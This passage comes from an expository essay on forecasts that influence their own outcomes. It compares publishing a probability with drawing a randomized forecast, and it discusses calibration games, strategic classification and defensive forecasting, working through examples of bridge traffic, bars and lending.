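| 0.9 − 0.7p² | 0.63 |
| 0.9 if p is below 0.6, otherwise 0.2 | none |
| 0.9 if p is below 0.95, otherwise 0.2 | 0.90 |

In the second row, small probabilities have little effect and large ones have a large effect. The correct probability solves 0.7p² + p − 0.9 = 0, which gives about 0.626. If the station published the lottery's 53 percent to these drivers, the bridge would jam about 70 percent of the time.

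In the third row, people treat anything below 60 percent as "clear" and the rest as "jam". The actual chance of a jam is 90 percent when they hear "clear" and 20 percent when they hear "jam". The station can't correctly announce 90, because people would hear it as "jam", or 20, because they would hear it as "clear". If the cut-off were 95 percent, the station could correctly announce 90, because people would hear it as "clear". With this audience, a correct announcement is impossible only when the cut-off is above 20 percent and no higher than 90. Finding out how people actually read such numbers takes experiments.

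The averaging assumption is exactly right for a lottery, but it can fail for a published probability. With a published probability, drivers hear the same number every morning instead of a mixture of announcements, and their response need not be proportional to that number. A driver who stays home only when the chance is at least 40 percent will drive when it is 30 percent.

It is also not enough for the drivers to split in the right proportions. In the original town, where everyone obeys the forecast, the fair coin puts every driver on the road on half the mornings and nobody on the others. Suppose the station instead publishes 50 percent, and each morning half the drivers treat this as "jam" and half as "clear". The average number of cars is the same as under the coin. But half the drivers now set out every day, so if the bridge can carry 60 percent of them, the chance of a jam is 0, not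 the 50 percent that averaging would predict.

### One equation is linear

The lottery's probability q must satisfy q = qa + (1 − q)b. The reactions a and b are fixed numbers and q only weights them, so the equation is linear, and it always has a solution. A published probability p must satisfy p = g(p), where g describes how people react to p. That reaction can be irregular, so the equation may have no solution.

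Suppose that, for the newspaper's bank, predicting "run" has the same effect as publishing 100 percent, and predicting "calm" has the same effect as publishing 0 percent. The probability of a run is then a = 0.946 after "run" and b = 0.081 after "calm". The only matching lottery predicts a run on 60 percent of days, and runs then happen on 60 percent of days. Publishing 60 percent would give the same frequency of runs, since it is one of three fixed points, but the newspaper could instead publish 10 percent, another fixed point, and have a run on only one day in ten.

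*Forecast Hedging and Calibration* (2022) contrasts two ways of balancing a forecaster's errors that correspond closely to these equations. The forecaster can publish a correct probability by finding a single number between 0 and 1 at which the gap between forecast and outcome is zero, which in general requires a fixed-point theorem. Or she can randomize among numbers so that their gaps cancel, which requires only a minimax theorem, a result about two-player games. For the less obedient drivers, the gap is 0.9 when she announces 0 and −0.8 when she announces 1. The gaps cancel if she announces 0 with probability 0.47 and 1 with probability 0.53, the odds of the matching lottery.

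The usual procedures for producing calibrated forecasts assume that whoever controls the event acts without seeing that day's forecast, and they work by finding linear fixed points, such as the stationary distribution of a Markov chain. Foster and Hart construct a procedure for forecasts that everyone sees in advance, using a looser kind of calibration that pools nearby forecasts. If people react to a public forecast through a continuous function g, then whenever the forecast is close to some c, the outcome is close to g(c). The forecasts can therefore be calibrated in this looser sense only if c is close to g(c) most of the time. Foster and Hart remark that a procedure that guarantees this calibration for every audience can find approximate fixed points of any continuous function, so it must in general be more complex than one that finds only linear fixed points.

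For that general task, Foster and Hart point to a class of problems called PPAD. Every problem in this class has a solution, but computer scientists have long believed that no method finds one quickly in every case. To find a matching lottery over ten outcomes, a forecaster needs the reactions to ten definite forecasts and then solves ten linear equations, which a computer can do in an instant. If she publishes probabilities for the same ten outcomes in steps of ten percentage points, she has 92,378 possible forecasts, and each could provoke a different reaction. The lottery keeps this advantage only while the list of outcomes is short enough to write down, as the padlock example showed.

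With only two outcomes, publishing a probability isn't hard either, as long as g is continuous. The station can approach a correct number by repeatedly halving a range, using only whether each try was too high or too low. In the town where g(p) = 1 − p², the announcer's first two tries were too low at 50 percent and too high at 75, so a correct number lies between them. At the midpoint, 62.5 percent, the actual chance is 61 percent. The station is now within a point of the answer, although it would need nearly 4,000 mornings of data to be reasonably sure which way to move next. With three or more outcomes, this method fails because an error is no longer simply too high or too low. When reactions are damped, the problem remains easy with any number of outcomes, because repeated correction works.

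The two remedies compare as follows:

| | Drawing a definite forecast | Publishing a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Object announced | One outcome, such as "jam", drawn with probability q | A number p, such as 63 percent |
| What people react to | The outcome named in the draw | The number |
| Equation to solve | q = qa + (1 − q)b | p = g(p) |
| Condition for existence | A finite list of forecasts is enough, however people react | A continuous g is enough; a jump can leave no solution |
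| Kind of correctness gained | Match in distribution, even if every draw is false | Self-consistent on each occasion, and calibrated over many |

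## Who sees the draw, and when

The radio station's coin flip has an effect because drivers hear the result before they leave home. The best-known theorem about randomized forecasts assumes that nobody who could change the event sees the draw in time to do so. A guarantee that holds in one case can fail in the other.

### Four arrangements

With a *public draw*, the station tosses its coin and broadcasts the result at seven. With a *hidden draw*, it broadcasts the odds but withholds the result until nine. With a *sealed forecast*, drivers learn neither the odds nor the result until nine. With *separate draws*, the station tosses a coin for each driver and sends her her own message.

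When the draw is public, drivers react to the forecast and make it wrong every time. If a fair coin's result stays hidden, half the forecasts come true whatever the drivers do, because traffic can't depend on a result that nobody has seen.

Drivers who know only the odds of the draw may react to them as they would to a published probability. Suppose the bridge jams with chance 1 − q² when the odds of drawing "jam" are q. The odds of drawing "jam" then equal the chance of a jam at 62 percent, compared with 50 percent for the public draw, and about 53 percent of the hidden forecasts come true.

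Researchers use "randomizing the forecast" for all four arrangements:

| Arrangement | What people know before they act | Where researchers assume it |
|---|---|---|
| Public draw | The forecast that came up | Predictions that influence outcomes; some models of people who game a classifier |
| Hidden draw | The odds | Calibration against an opponent who knows the forecaster's method; other models of gaming |
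| Sealed forecast | Neither | Calibration for events that take no notice of forecasts, such as rain |
| Separate draws | Their own message | Route guidance |

In Perdomo's model, the forecaster draws a number and reveals it, and the outcome may depend on that number in any way. Calibration theory assumes a different order of events.

### The calibration game

Statisticians study calibration as a repeated game between a forecaster and an opponent who controls the event. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, describe a version with a hidden draw. Each round has four steps:

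1. The forecaster chooses a lottery over probabilities, such as 30 or 70 percent with equal odds.
2. The opponent sees the lottery and chooses the chance of the event, which may be 0 or 1.
3. The forecaster draws a number from her lottery, and at the same moment the event happens or doesn't.
4. Both players learn the number and the outcome, and can use them in later rounds.

The forecaster wants a low *calibration error*. For each probability she has announced, the scorer finds the gap between that probability and how often the event happened in the rounds when she announced it. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by how often she used each probability. Suppose she announced 30 percent in 60 rounds and the event happened in 24 of them, or 40 percent. In another 40 rounds she announced 80 percent and the event happened in 28, or 70 percent. Both gaps are 10 points, so her calibration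 error is 10 points.

An opponent who sees the number before he chooses can keep every forecast at least 50 points off. He makes the event happen if the number is below 50 percent and prevents it otherwise. Drawing the number at random doesn't help against him. If the forecaster draws from 30 and 70, the event happens after every 30 and never after a 70, so both numbers are 70 points off. The scorer treats each number separately, so these opposite errors don't cancel.

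*A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (V'yugin, 2008) attributes this construction to a 1985 paper by Oakes and notes that Dawid gave a different proof the same year. *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible* (Vovk and Shafer, 2005) traces the idea back at least to Hilary Putnam in 1963.

If a forecaster's method doesn't randomize, Oakes's opponent can calculate her next forecast from the method and the past outcomes. Foster and Hart point out that it then makes no difference whether the opponent sees the forecast or calculates it. So no method without randomizing can guarantee calibration, even if the forecaster keeps every forecast secret.

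Vovk and Shafer also describe the forecaster's failure in terms of bets. Suppose she must buy or sell, at a price equal to her probability, tickets that pay one dollar if the event happens. If she announces 40 percent, a gambler with 60 dollars buys 100 tickets for 40 dollars. The opponent makes the event happen, the tickets pay 100 dollars, and the gambler has 120. When she announces 50 percent or more, the gambler sells tickets instead and the opponent prevents the event. By choosing the right number of tickets, the gambler doubles his money every round.

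### How hiding the draw helps

The forecaster can do much better if the opponent has to choose the outcome before he sees the forecast she draws. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who randomizes can bring her announced probabilities as close as she likes to the observed frequencies, whatever the sequence of events.

In the lottery over 30 and 70 percent, for example, an opponent who knows only the odds can't make the event depend on which number is drawn, so over many rounds it happens about equally often after each. If he makes it happen half the time, both numbers are only 20 points off, and the forecaster can see from the record that she should move both toward 50. If he always makes it happen, she can see that both are too low.

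That explains how she can respond to a simple opponent, but the theorem also covers opponents who keep changing their behavior. In *Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (2011) give a short proof. They restrict the forecaster to multiples of a small step, such as one percentage point, and treat her calibration error as her loss and the opponent's gain. Suppose he had to reveal his strategy in advance, including the odds of any coins he tosses but not how they land. She could then work out the chance of the event in each round and announce it, rounded to the nearest step, and she would be nearly calibrated in the long run.

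She therefore has a good reply to every strategy the opponent could reveal. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, she also has a single randomized strategy that does as well against all of them, so she doesn't need him to reveal his.

If the forecaster rounds, some error can remain even when the draw is hidden. V'yugin considers an opponent who prevents the event whenever the forecaster is more likely than not to draw a number above 50 percent, and otherwise makes it happen. If her possible numbers are always at least a fixed distance apart, this opponent can repeatedly raise her error to at least a quarter of that distance. With whole percentages, that is a quarter of a percentage point, which few audiences would notice.

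Calibration also takes time. Gupta and Ramdas allow the forecaster a small fixed tolerance and show that, against the worst opponent, her expected error beyond that tolerance shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of rounds. Halving this excess error takes about four times as many rounds, and no method for the hidden-draw game shrinks it faster.

We can infer little from the theorem about what the forecaster knows. If it rains every other day, a forecast of 50 percent every day is calibrated, and so is a forecast that alternates correctly between 0 and 100 percent. Foster and Vohra remark that calibration can't distinguish a person with no knowledge of weather from someone who knows the true probabilities.

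### Why the theorem does not cover public forecasts

People must see a forecast before the outcome to act on it, which puts them in the position of an opponent who sees the draw. Vovk and Shafer, who extend the theorem from calibration to other statistical tests, state explicitly that randomizing serves to conceal each forecast until the outcome is known. A forecaster who publishes her draw before the outcome loses that protection.

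Suppose the station in the town with the free buses draws a probability at random each morning and announces it. The chance of a jam is 80 percent after a number below 50 and 30 percent after any other, so every number is at least 20 points off. No method of drawing the number can bring the calibration error below 20 points, because people react to the announced number the same way whether the station drew it or chose it.

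If officials had to order the buses the evening before, knowing only the odds, the station could be calibrated to within rounding error. But its forecast would come too late to help with that decision.

The theorem can still cover forecasts that someone acts on, provided that the people being forecast don't see them before acting. In *Calibration and Correlated Equilibrium* (Foster and Vohra, 1997), players in a repeated game forecast each other's moves and choose the best reply. If everyone moves at once, the others can't react to a player's latest draw, so she can act on her forecast and still be calibrated. A farmer who uses a rain forecast to decide whether to harvest is in a similar position, because the rain doesn't depend on the forecast.

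A forecaster who must publish first can be calibrated only in a looser sense, such as Foster and Hart's, which pools nearby forecasts. Perdomo's guarantee for a finite set of tests requires each test to vary continuously with the forecast, so no test can treat 49.99 and 50 percent as unrelated.

Gupta and Ramdas instead let the forecaster announce a narrow range, such as 49 to 51 percent. After seeing the outcome, the scorer counts her forecast as 51 if the event happened and as 49 if it didn't. She can then be calibrated without randomizing, even against an opponent who sees the range before he acts. With ranges up to two points wide and a tolerance of one point, her error after 5,000 rounds is at most one point beyond the tolerance.

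### A separate draw for each person

Another disadvantage of a public draw is that if everyone obeys it, they all move together. Suppose a bar has 100 regulars and is pleasant with up to 60 people in it. A website forecasts each evening whether the bar will be pleasant or crowded. If it forecasts a pleasant evening, all 100 go and the bar is crowded. If it forecasts a crowd, nobody goes. Drawing "pleasant" on 60 percent of evenings gives an average attendance of 60, but attendance on any one evening is 0 or 100. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is 49.

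Now suppose the website makes a separate draw for each regular. Each one receives "pleasant" with probability 60 percent, independently of the others, and goes out only if she receives it. The average attendance is again 60, but the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 4.9. Between 55 and 65 people come on roughly three evenings in four.

The bar is still over its limit on about 46 evenings in 100, because the website's odds make average attendance equal to the limit. If the website lowers the odds to 50 percent, the bar is over its limit on only about 2 evenings in 100, but average attendance falls by ten.

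If the website draws separately for each regular, there is no longer one forecast for the evening. Some regulars receive "pleasant" and others "crowded", so some of the messages are almost certain to be false. The website can still make the probability of sending "pleasant" equal the probability that the bar is pleasant. If it sends "pleasant" with probability s, the bar is pleasant when at most 60 of 100 regulars receive that message. The probability of this falls continuously from 1 to 0 as s rises from 0 to 1, so it equals s at exactly one point, about 59.3 percent. Nearly half of all messages then come true, compared with none under a single public draw.

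The website can avoid the remaining variation by choosing exactly 60 regulars at random and sending "pleasant" to them and "crowded" to the rest. Attendance is then 60 every evening, and all 60 "pleasant" messages are true. The 40 "crowded" messages are false, but if one of their recipients went anyway, she would be the sixty-first guest and her message would be true.

*Information Design in Non-atomic Routing Games with Partial Participation* (2020) makes the same distinction for traffic. It defines a public signaling policy as a rule for choosing a randomized message to everyone, based on the actual state of the roads. A private signaling policy gives drivers randomized route recommendations, which can differ between drivers.

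*The Power of Signaling* (2020) gives an example in which private messages reduce congestion but no public message does. In a simple version, drivers choose between two shortcuts and a main road that always takes an hour. Each day one shortcut is good and the other takes two hours, but drivers don't know which is which. The good one takes an hour if everyone uses it, half an hour if half do, and so on.

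If the radio announces which shortcut is good, everyone takes it and the trip lasts an hour. Vaguer public messages don't shorten the trip. If a navigation service instead tells a randomly chosen half of the drivers which shortcut is good, those drivers take it and arrive in half an hour. The others stay on the main road, because guessing a shortcut would take them an hour and a quarter on average. The average trip falls to 45 minutes.

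These messages are about road conditions or which route to take, and the planner, unlike the bar's website, has information that the audience lacks. In both cases, the improvement comes from giving different people different messages, which a broadcast can't do.

### When showing the draw helps

In the calibration game, the forecaster gains by hiding her draw. In one setting where people game a *classifier*, a rule that sorts cases into groups, it is better to show the draw. *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (Ahmadi, Blum and Yang, 2024) models a decision-maker, such as a lender, who accepts or rejects applicants one at a time. Applicants can change what the lender sees, for instance by holding several credit cards, without becoming more likely to repay.

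The lender chooses a lottery over rules. An adversary sees the lottery and picks the next applicant. In one version of the model, the applicant also knows only the lottery when she decides what to change. In the other, the lender draws a rule and shows it to her before she decides.

The measure of success is *regret*, the number of mistakes the lender makes minus the number that the best single rule on a given list would have made if the same applicants had gamed that rule instead. If regret grows linearly, meaning roughly in proportion to the number of applicants, the lender keeps making more mistakes per applicant than the best rule. If it grows sublinearly, the excess mistakes per applicant shrink toward zero.

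Ahmadi and colleagues show that regret can grow linearly when applicants react to the lottery. Their example has a central profile surrounded by, say, ten others. An applicant at the center can switch to any outer profile, but one at an outer profile can switch only to the center. Each of the ten rules on the list accepts one outer profile and rejects every other profile.

If the lottery gives some profile at least an even chance of acceptance, the adversary sends an unqualified applicant who has that profile or can switch to it. If no profile has an even chance, he sends a qualified applicant from the center. Either way, the lender has at least an even chance of being wrong about each applicant, while at most one of the ten rules would have been wrong. After 1,000 applicants, the lender expects at least 500 mistakes, and the best rule would have made at most 100. The expected regret is therefore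 at least 400, and this minimum doubles if the number of applicants does.

Suppose the lender draws one of the ten rules with equal odds and shows it to the applicant. A qualified applicant at the center switches to the accepted profile and gets her loan. If she knew only the odds, she would have to guess, and the lender would wrongly reject her nine times in ten. An unqualified applicant at an outer profile gets a loan only when the draw favors that profile, one time in ten. Here the lender benefits from letting qualified applicants respond to the rule.

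Showing the draw also helps the lender learn. The lender can occasionally use a rule that accepts everyone and announce this in advance. Applicants then have no reason to alter their profiles, so the lender sees each applicant's true profile. Once the lender also knows whether she was qualified, it can work out how every rule on the list would have treated her.

With these methods, Ahmadi and colleagues obtain regret that grows roughly as T^(3/4) for T applicants, even against an adversary who adapts. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, reduce this to the square root of T. That is the best possible rate, and it is the same as when nobody can game the rules. Ignoring constants and logarithms, regret after 10,000 applicants falls from about 1,000 mistakes to about 100. When the list of rules is long compared with the number of applicants,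 the lender can achieve the better rate only by sometimes using rules that aren't on the list, such as accepting everyone.

Hiding the draw can still help a lender. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, consider a lender who draws a new rule for each applicant and reveals only the odds. The best lottery is never less accurate than the best fixed rule, because a lottery can give that rule a probability of 1. It is more accurate if the best fixed rule makes mistakes and two equally good rules require different kinds of gaming. An applicant who can't game both must either game one and hope it is drawn, or not game at all.

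This is consistent with Ahmadi and colleagues' work because the papers make different comparisons. Geary and Gouk compare the best lottery with the best fixed rule for a given population. Ahmadi and colleagues study how well a lender can do while still learning, when an adversary chooses the applicants.

A lender that hides the draw must also keep to the odds it promised. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which applicants have scores from 1 to 100 and are qualified from 50 up. Raising a score by one point costs a third of what acceptance is worth. A fixed cut-off of 52 accepts exactly the qualified applicants, but those at 50 and 51 have to bear the cost of raising their scores to 52.

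The lender could instead accept a third of applicants at 49, two thirds at 50, and everyone from 51 up. No applicant would then gain by changing her score. But once applicants stop changing their scores, the lender can do better by dropping the lottery without telling them and accepting everyone from 50 up. Braverman and Garg prove that this incentive exists whenever a lottery is more accurate than every fixed rule.

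The case for showing the draw applies only partly to forecasts. In the lending model, the adversary must pick the applicant before the draw, as the opponent does in the calibration game. The applicant sees the draw, but her response doesn't change whether she is qualified. Drivers who hear a public forecast determine whether the bridge jams, so showing them the draw lets them determine the outcome after seeing it, which the adversary in the lending model can't do. The measure of success matters too, because regret counts wrong loan decisions, not false announcements. A station that cared only about getting drivers across the bridge might do well to show them its draws, even if every forecast it announced turned out false.

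## Randomizing between two nearby probabilities

A forecaster can also combine the two remedies by choosing at random between two almost equal probabilities and announcing the result. In the town with the free buses, the station could draw either 49 or 50 percent each morning. The town reacts to the announced number, so the chance of a jam is 80 percent after an announcement of 49 percent and 30 percent after an announcement of 50 percent.

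An announcement of 49 is therefore 31 points too low, and an announcement of 50 is 20 points too high. The errors cancel if the station draws 49 on 20 mornings out of 51 and 50 on the other 31. Over 5,100 mornings it can expect these totals:

| Announcement | Mornings | Sum of announced chances | Jams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 percent | 2,000 | 980 | 1,600 |
| 50 percent | 3,100 | 1,550 | 930 |
| Total | 5,100 | 2,530 | 2,530 |

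On average, the station's forecasts match the frequency of jams, at about 49.6 percent. The station could also achieve this by randomly announcing 0 or 100 percent, but its announcements would then be off by 80 or 70 points instead of 31 or 20.

### A pair exists for every reaction

The same construction works for any reaction function g on the range from 0 to 1, however many jumps it has. If no probability is self-consistent, then for any gap, however small, we can find two probabilities within that gap of each other and a lottery over them that makes the forecast match the resulting probability on average.

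To prove this, take all the numbers p with g(p) ≥ p, for which the event is at least as likely as announced. Zero is one of them, because g(0) can't be negative. Let s be their supremum, the smallest number that none of them exceeds. There are three cases:

- If g(s) = s, then s is self-consistent.
- If g(s) > s, then s is below 1, because no chance exceeds 1. Every number above s has g(p) < p, so the forecaster can pair s with a number just above it.
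- If g(s) < s, then s is above 0, and there are numbers with g(p) ≥ p as close below s as we like. Otherwise a smaller number than s would do as the supremum. The forecaster can pair s with one of these, unless it happens to be self-consistent.

Call the lower number of the pair p₁ and the upper one p₂. The lower is too low by u = g(p₁) − p₁, and the upper is too high by v = p₂ − g(p₂). If the forecaster draws p₁ with probability λ = v/(u + v), then λu = (1 − λ)v, and therefore

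λp₁ + (1 − λ)p₂ = λg(p₁) + (1 − λ)g(p₂).

The left side is the mean announcement and the right side is the frequency of the event. Unlike in the proof for continuous reactions, g(p) − p may jump over zero here, and the lottery averages the values on either side of the jump.

### A small jump and a full swing

In Perdomo's example of one-point errors, the supremum is 50 percent. An announcement of 50 percent is one point too low and one just above it is one point too high, so the errors cancel on average if the forecaster chooses between them with a fair coin. If the two announcements are 50 and 50.2 percent, the event has a 51 percent chance after the lower one and a 49.2 percent chance after the higher one. Announcements and chances both average 50.1 percent.

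The two probabilities needn't be close for forecasts to match the event's chances on average. A coin toss between forecasts of 50 and 90 percent would also match on average if the event's chances under those forecasts were 51 and 89 percent, respectively. Closeness matters only for stricter standards.

Few people would mind an error of one percentage point. But in Farina and Perdomo's example, the chance of a jam falls from 1 to 0 as the announcement passes 0.5, which is the largest possible swing. Suppose the station announces 0.50 with probability 0.505 and 0.51 otherwise. Over 101 mornings, it can expect to announce 0.50 about 51 times and 0.51 about 50 times. With those counts, the announced probabilities add up to 25.5 + 25.5 = 51, and the bridge jams 51 times, so the mean forecast and the frequency of jams are both about 0.505. Yet the bridge jams every time the station announces 0.50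 and never when it announces 0.51.

A forecaster can arrive at such a pair without trying to. Suppose she first announces 50 percent and then, each morning, the share of past mornings with a jam. Her announcements are 50, 100, 50, 67, 50, 60, 50 and 57 percent, and every second one falls closer to 50. Farina and Perdomo show that drawing at random from a long record like this is nearly stable in hindsight. Their formula puts the numbers at or just below 50 percent, but that must be a sign error, because every announcement up to 50 percent causes a jam and a stable lottery here needs numbers on both sides of the jump.

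### Which tests the pair passes

Perdomo judges forecasts by a collection of tests. In the simplest version, a test gives each announced probability p a weight c(p) and averages c(p)(y − p) over all occasions, where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The forecaster passes if the average is close to zero. If every weight is 1, the test checks only whether the average forecast matches how often the event happens. If one probability has weight 1 and all others have weight 0, the test checks the calibration of that probability.

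For a lottery over p₁ and p₂ with the odds given above, the average is

λu[c(p₁) − c(p₂)].

If the weights vary continuously with p, then c(p₁) and c(p₂) get closer as p₁ and p₂ do, and the average goes to zero. In the full-swing example, λu is about 0.25. A test with c(p) = p gives an average with a magnitude of about 0.0025, which is too small to distinguish from chance in most records. A test with weight 1 at 0.50 and weight 0 elsewhere gives 0.25, and moving the upper number closer to 0.50 doesn't shrink it.

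How small the gap between the two probabilities must be depends on the tests. Once the forecaster has settled on 0.50 and 0.51, someone can still choose a test whose weights fall continuously from 1 to 0 between them. Perdomo states his result for all bounded continuous tests at once, which is too strong. His calculation shows that for each test a small enough gap works, and that a single gap can work for all tests whose weights change no faster than some fixed rate.

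### Smooth calibration and fixed alternation

Foster and Hart build the same tolerance into the measure of calibration. In their example, it rains on 10 of the 200 days with a forecast of 30.01 percent and on 80 of the 100 days with a forecast of 29.99 percent. The ordinary calibration error is about 33 percentage points. But all 300 forecasts are close to 30 percent, and it rains on 90 of the 300 days, or 30 percent.

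*Smooth calibration* groups days with nearby forecasts. For each day, the scorer gives weight 1 to days with the same forecast and usually less weight to days with more distant forecasts. The weight may change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the forecast. She then takes the difference between the weighted average of the forecasts and the weighted average of the outcomes. The score is the average size of this difference over all days. A method is smoothly calibrated if, in the long run, it keeps the score below a chosen tolerance whatever the weather, for every choice of weights within the limit.

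Foster and Hart consider an agent who makes it rain whenever the forecast is below 50 percent. Their forecaster announces 50.01 percent on odd days and 49.99 percent on even days. It stays dry on odd days and rains on even days, so the ordinary calibration error is 50.01 points. The smooth error pools days with similar forecasts, giving less weight to forecasts that are further apart. If the weights fall steadily to zero at a distance of one percentage point, the smooth error is only about half a point. If they fall to zero within a hundredth of a point, the two forecasts are no longer pooled, and the error is again 50.01 points.

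In this example, the forecaster only needs to announce the two numbers in the right proportions, and can do this with a fixed schedule as well as with a random draw. In the full-swing town, the station could announce 0.50 on 51 of every 101 mornings and 0.51 on the other 50, and the totals would agree exactly.

A fixed schedule works only against a known reaction. If the agent made it rain every day, a forecaster alternating between just above and just below 50 percent would be about 50 points off by any measure of calibration. Foster and Hart's procedure for forecasts seen in advance is smoothly calibrated against every agent and never randomizes. It uses only a fixed number of recent days and picks forecasts from a finite list. They note that an earlier method of Foster's, which randomizes between two very close numbers such as 29.99 and 30.01 percent, is also smoothly calibrated when the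 agent sees which number was drawn.

### Finding a lottery without knowing the reaction

The supremum proof is little help to a forecaster who doesn't know g. Perdomo shows that she can find a suitable lottery from experience alone, using an *online* method, which chooses each forecast from the record so far and then learns the outcome. For the station, his procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a finite list of tests whose weights vary continuously with the forecast.
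2. On each of n mornings, let the online method choose a probability, announce it and record whether the bridge jams.
3. Keep the list of n announced probabilities.
4. From then on, draw one entry from the list each morning, with equal odds, and announce it.

The online method needs a guarantee that holds for every sequence of outcomes, even when an opponent chooses the outcomes after seeing the forecast. For each test, the total of c(p)(y − p) over n mornings must grow no faster than roughly the square root of n, so that the average shrinks like n^(−1/2).

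This guarantee carries over to the lottery in step 4 because people react to the number they hear. If the lottery draws 47 percent, they react as they did when the online method chose it. Drawing from the list therefore reproduces the original record on average, apart from chance variation in the original outcomes, which with high probability adds only another error of order n^(−1/2).

For ten tests and 99 percent confidence, Perdomo's bound on the error is about 0.14 after 10,000 mornings and 0.014 after a million. In general, no method can improve on this n^(−1/2) rate, because even estimating a fixed chance from n trials has an error of that order.

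The theorem does not require the reaction to be continuous, because the reaction only supplies the outcomes and the online method can handle any outcomes. But the reaction must stay the same. If the town started running its buses at 40 percent instead of 50, a list made before the change might no longer pass the tests, and the station would have to go back to step 2.

The procedure also covers forecasts about individuals. A school would keep n rules, each turning facts about a student into a probability, and draw one at random for each student. The tests can also depend on those facts, so the school can check its forecasts separately for, say, students with poor attendance. The randomly drawn forecasts would still match outcomes closely enough to pass, although Perdomo shows that forecasts can pass such tests without being accurate.

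### Forecasting by correcting past errors

The online method Perdomo uses in step 2 is a form of *defensive forecasting*, which Vovk, Takemura and Shafer introduced in 2005. Perdomo and Recht (2025), in *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, describe it as bookkeeping, because the forecaster chooses each number to offset her past errors and needs no theory of what will happen next.

If she only wants her average forecast to match the frequency of the event, she can start with 0 percent. After that, she announces 100 percent whenever the number of past events exceeds the sum of her past forecasts, and 0 percent otherwise. This is the same as repeating yesterday's outcome. After T days, her average forecast differs from the event's frequency by at most 1/T.

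For a longer list of tests, she computes a score for every probability p that she might announce next:

S(p) = Σᵢ k(p, pᵢ)(yᵢ − pᵢ).

Here pᵢ and yᵢ are her earlier forecasts and their outcomes, and k(p, pᵢ) is the sum of c(p)c(pᵢ) over all the tests. Past errors count heavily if the tests give p and the earlier forecast similar weights. She then follows three rules:

- If S(1) is zero or positive, she announces 100 percent.
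- Otherwise, if S(0) is zero or negative, she announces 0 percent.
- Otherwise S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, and she searches between them, by repeatedly halving the range, for a p with S(p) = 0.

Each rule ensures that (y − p)S(p) is zero or negative whether or not the event happens, which keeps the errors from building up. Suppose she squares each test's running total and adds up the squares. Each day changes this sum by 2(y − p)S(p), which is never positive, plus at most 1 for each test if the weights lie between −1 and 1. With ten tests, the sum is at most 100,000 after 10,000 days, so no single total can exceed about 316, or an average of 3.2 percentage points per day.

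The search in the last rule relies on the intermediate value theorem, as the proof for continuous reactions did. Here, though, the theorem applies to the score S, which is continuous because the tests are, even if the drivers' reaction jumps at any point.

Random rounding is used when the tests themselves are discontinuous, as they are in ordinary calibration. *Forecast Hedging and Calibration* describes a forecaster who can announce only numbers on a grid, such as whole percentages. For each number, she tracks how many more events occurred than she forecast. If no count is zero, some number with a positive count is just below one with a negative count. Suppose there have been three jams too many after forecasts of 49 percent and one too few after forecasts of 50. She draws 49 with probability 1/4 and 50 with probability 3/4, so that the two counts, weighted by these probabilities, average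 zero. The supremum proof weights its two numbers in the same way, but it balances the errors the reaction will cause instead of past errors.

She can also calculate an exact forecast first and then round it at random. On a grid with steps of five points, 89 percent becomes 90 with probability 0.8 and 85 with probability 0.2, which keeps the average at 89. Perdomo and Recht print these two odds the wrong way round, but their argument works only with the odds given here. The chance of announcing 90 rises gradually as the exact forecast approaches 90 and falls gradually beyond it, so a test that singles out the number 90 becomes a continuous test of the exact forecast.

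In *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting*, Vovk (2007) proves a general version. The forecaster averages each test over nearby forecasts, finds a probability that passes the averaged test, and draws one of the forecasts near that probability at random, using the same weights. These forecasts can be as close together as she likes, and she never needs more than two for an event that either happens or doesn't. Because of V'yugin's result on rounding, though, she can't keep using one fixed grid of forecasts forever.

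In Vovk's game, the outcome comes before the draw, and random rounding has to stay hidden in this way to guarantee ordinary calibration.

### Does anyone act on a difference of one point?

A critic could object that the forecaster passes these tests only because they are too coarse to detect her errors. In the full-swing town, every announcement is off by about 50 points, yet the smooth score is near zero because the scorer pools mornings that have only a similar forecast in common.

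*Forecast Hedging and Calibration* replies that people who use forecasts have little reason to treat 49.99 and 50.01 percent differently. Someone who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain exceeds 50 percent loses little by either taking or leaving it when the chance is very close to 50. She could randomize near her cut-off, so that her behavior changes gradually with the forecast.

The indifference argument assumes that the true chance is close to the forecast. Hartline, Wu and Yang (2025), in *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making*, consider a forecaster who announces 50.01 percent on half of all days, when it never rains, and 49.99 percent on the other half, when it always does. The smooth calibration error is about a hundredth of a percentage point. A person who takes an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50 percent carries it on every dry day and leaves it at home on every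 wet one. If her chance of taking it instead rises steadily from 0 at a forecast of 45 percent to 1 at 55, she is right on about half of all days, as she would be with a constant forecast of 50 percent. Gradual behavior therefore protects her from being wrong every day.

Hartline and colleagues also propose a fix for people who keep a sharp cut-off. The forecaster adds random noise to each number before announcing it. If the noise is about a point wide, an announcement of 50.3 percent is almost equally likely to have started as 49.99 or 50.01, so it rains on about half of those days. The ordinary calibration error falls from 50 points to on the order of one point. This works only if the rain does not depend on the noisy number. If an agent hears the announcement and makes it rain whenever the number is below 50 percent, the error returns to about 50 points.

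The reply is weakest for public forecasts, where the users of the forecast also bring about the outcome. From the definitions of u and v,

u + v = [g(p₁) − g(p₂)] + (p₂ − p₁).

Suppose p₁ and p₂ are one point apart and nobody acts on the difference, so the actual chance also differs by at most one point. The two errors then add up to at most two points, so the smaller is at most one. The forecaster could publish the number with the smaller error every day instead of randomizing. Randomizing between the two helps her much only when people react very differently to them.

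In the bus town, that person is whoever orders the buses. A commuter who treats the two announcements as the same will plan every morning for roughly even odds of a jam, although the actual chance is always either 80 or 30 percent.

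## Random answers to questions about a probability

A forecaster who says only that a probability is at least or at most some threshold can pick between the two answers at random and still be right every time, if the probability equals the threshold. When the chance is exactly 50 percent, for example, "at least 50 percent" and "at most 50 percent" are both true, so she could toss a coin to choose between them. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) used this overlap to let computer programs predict other programs that are predicting them.

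### The rules for an answer

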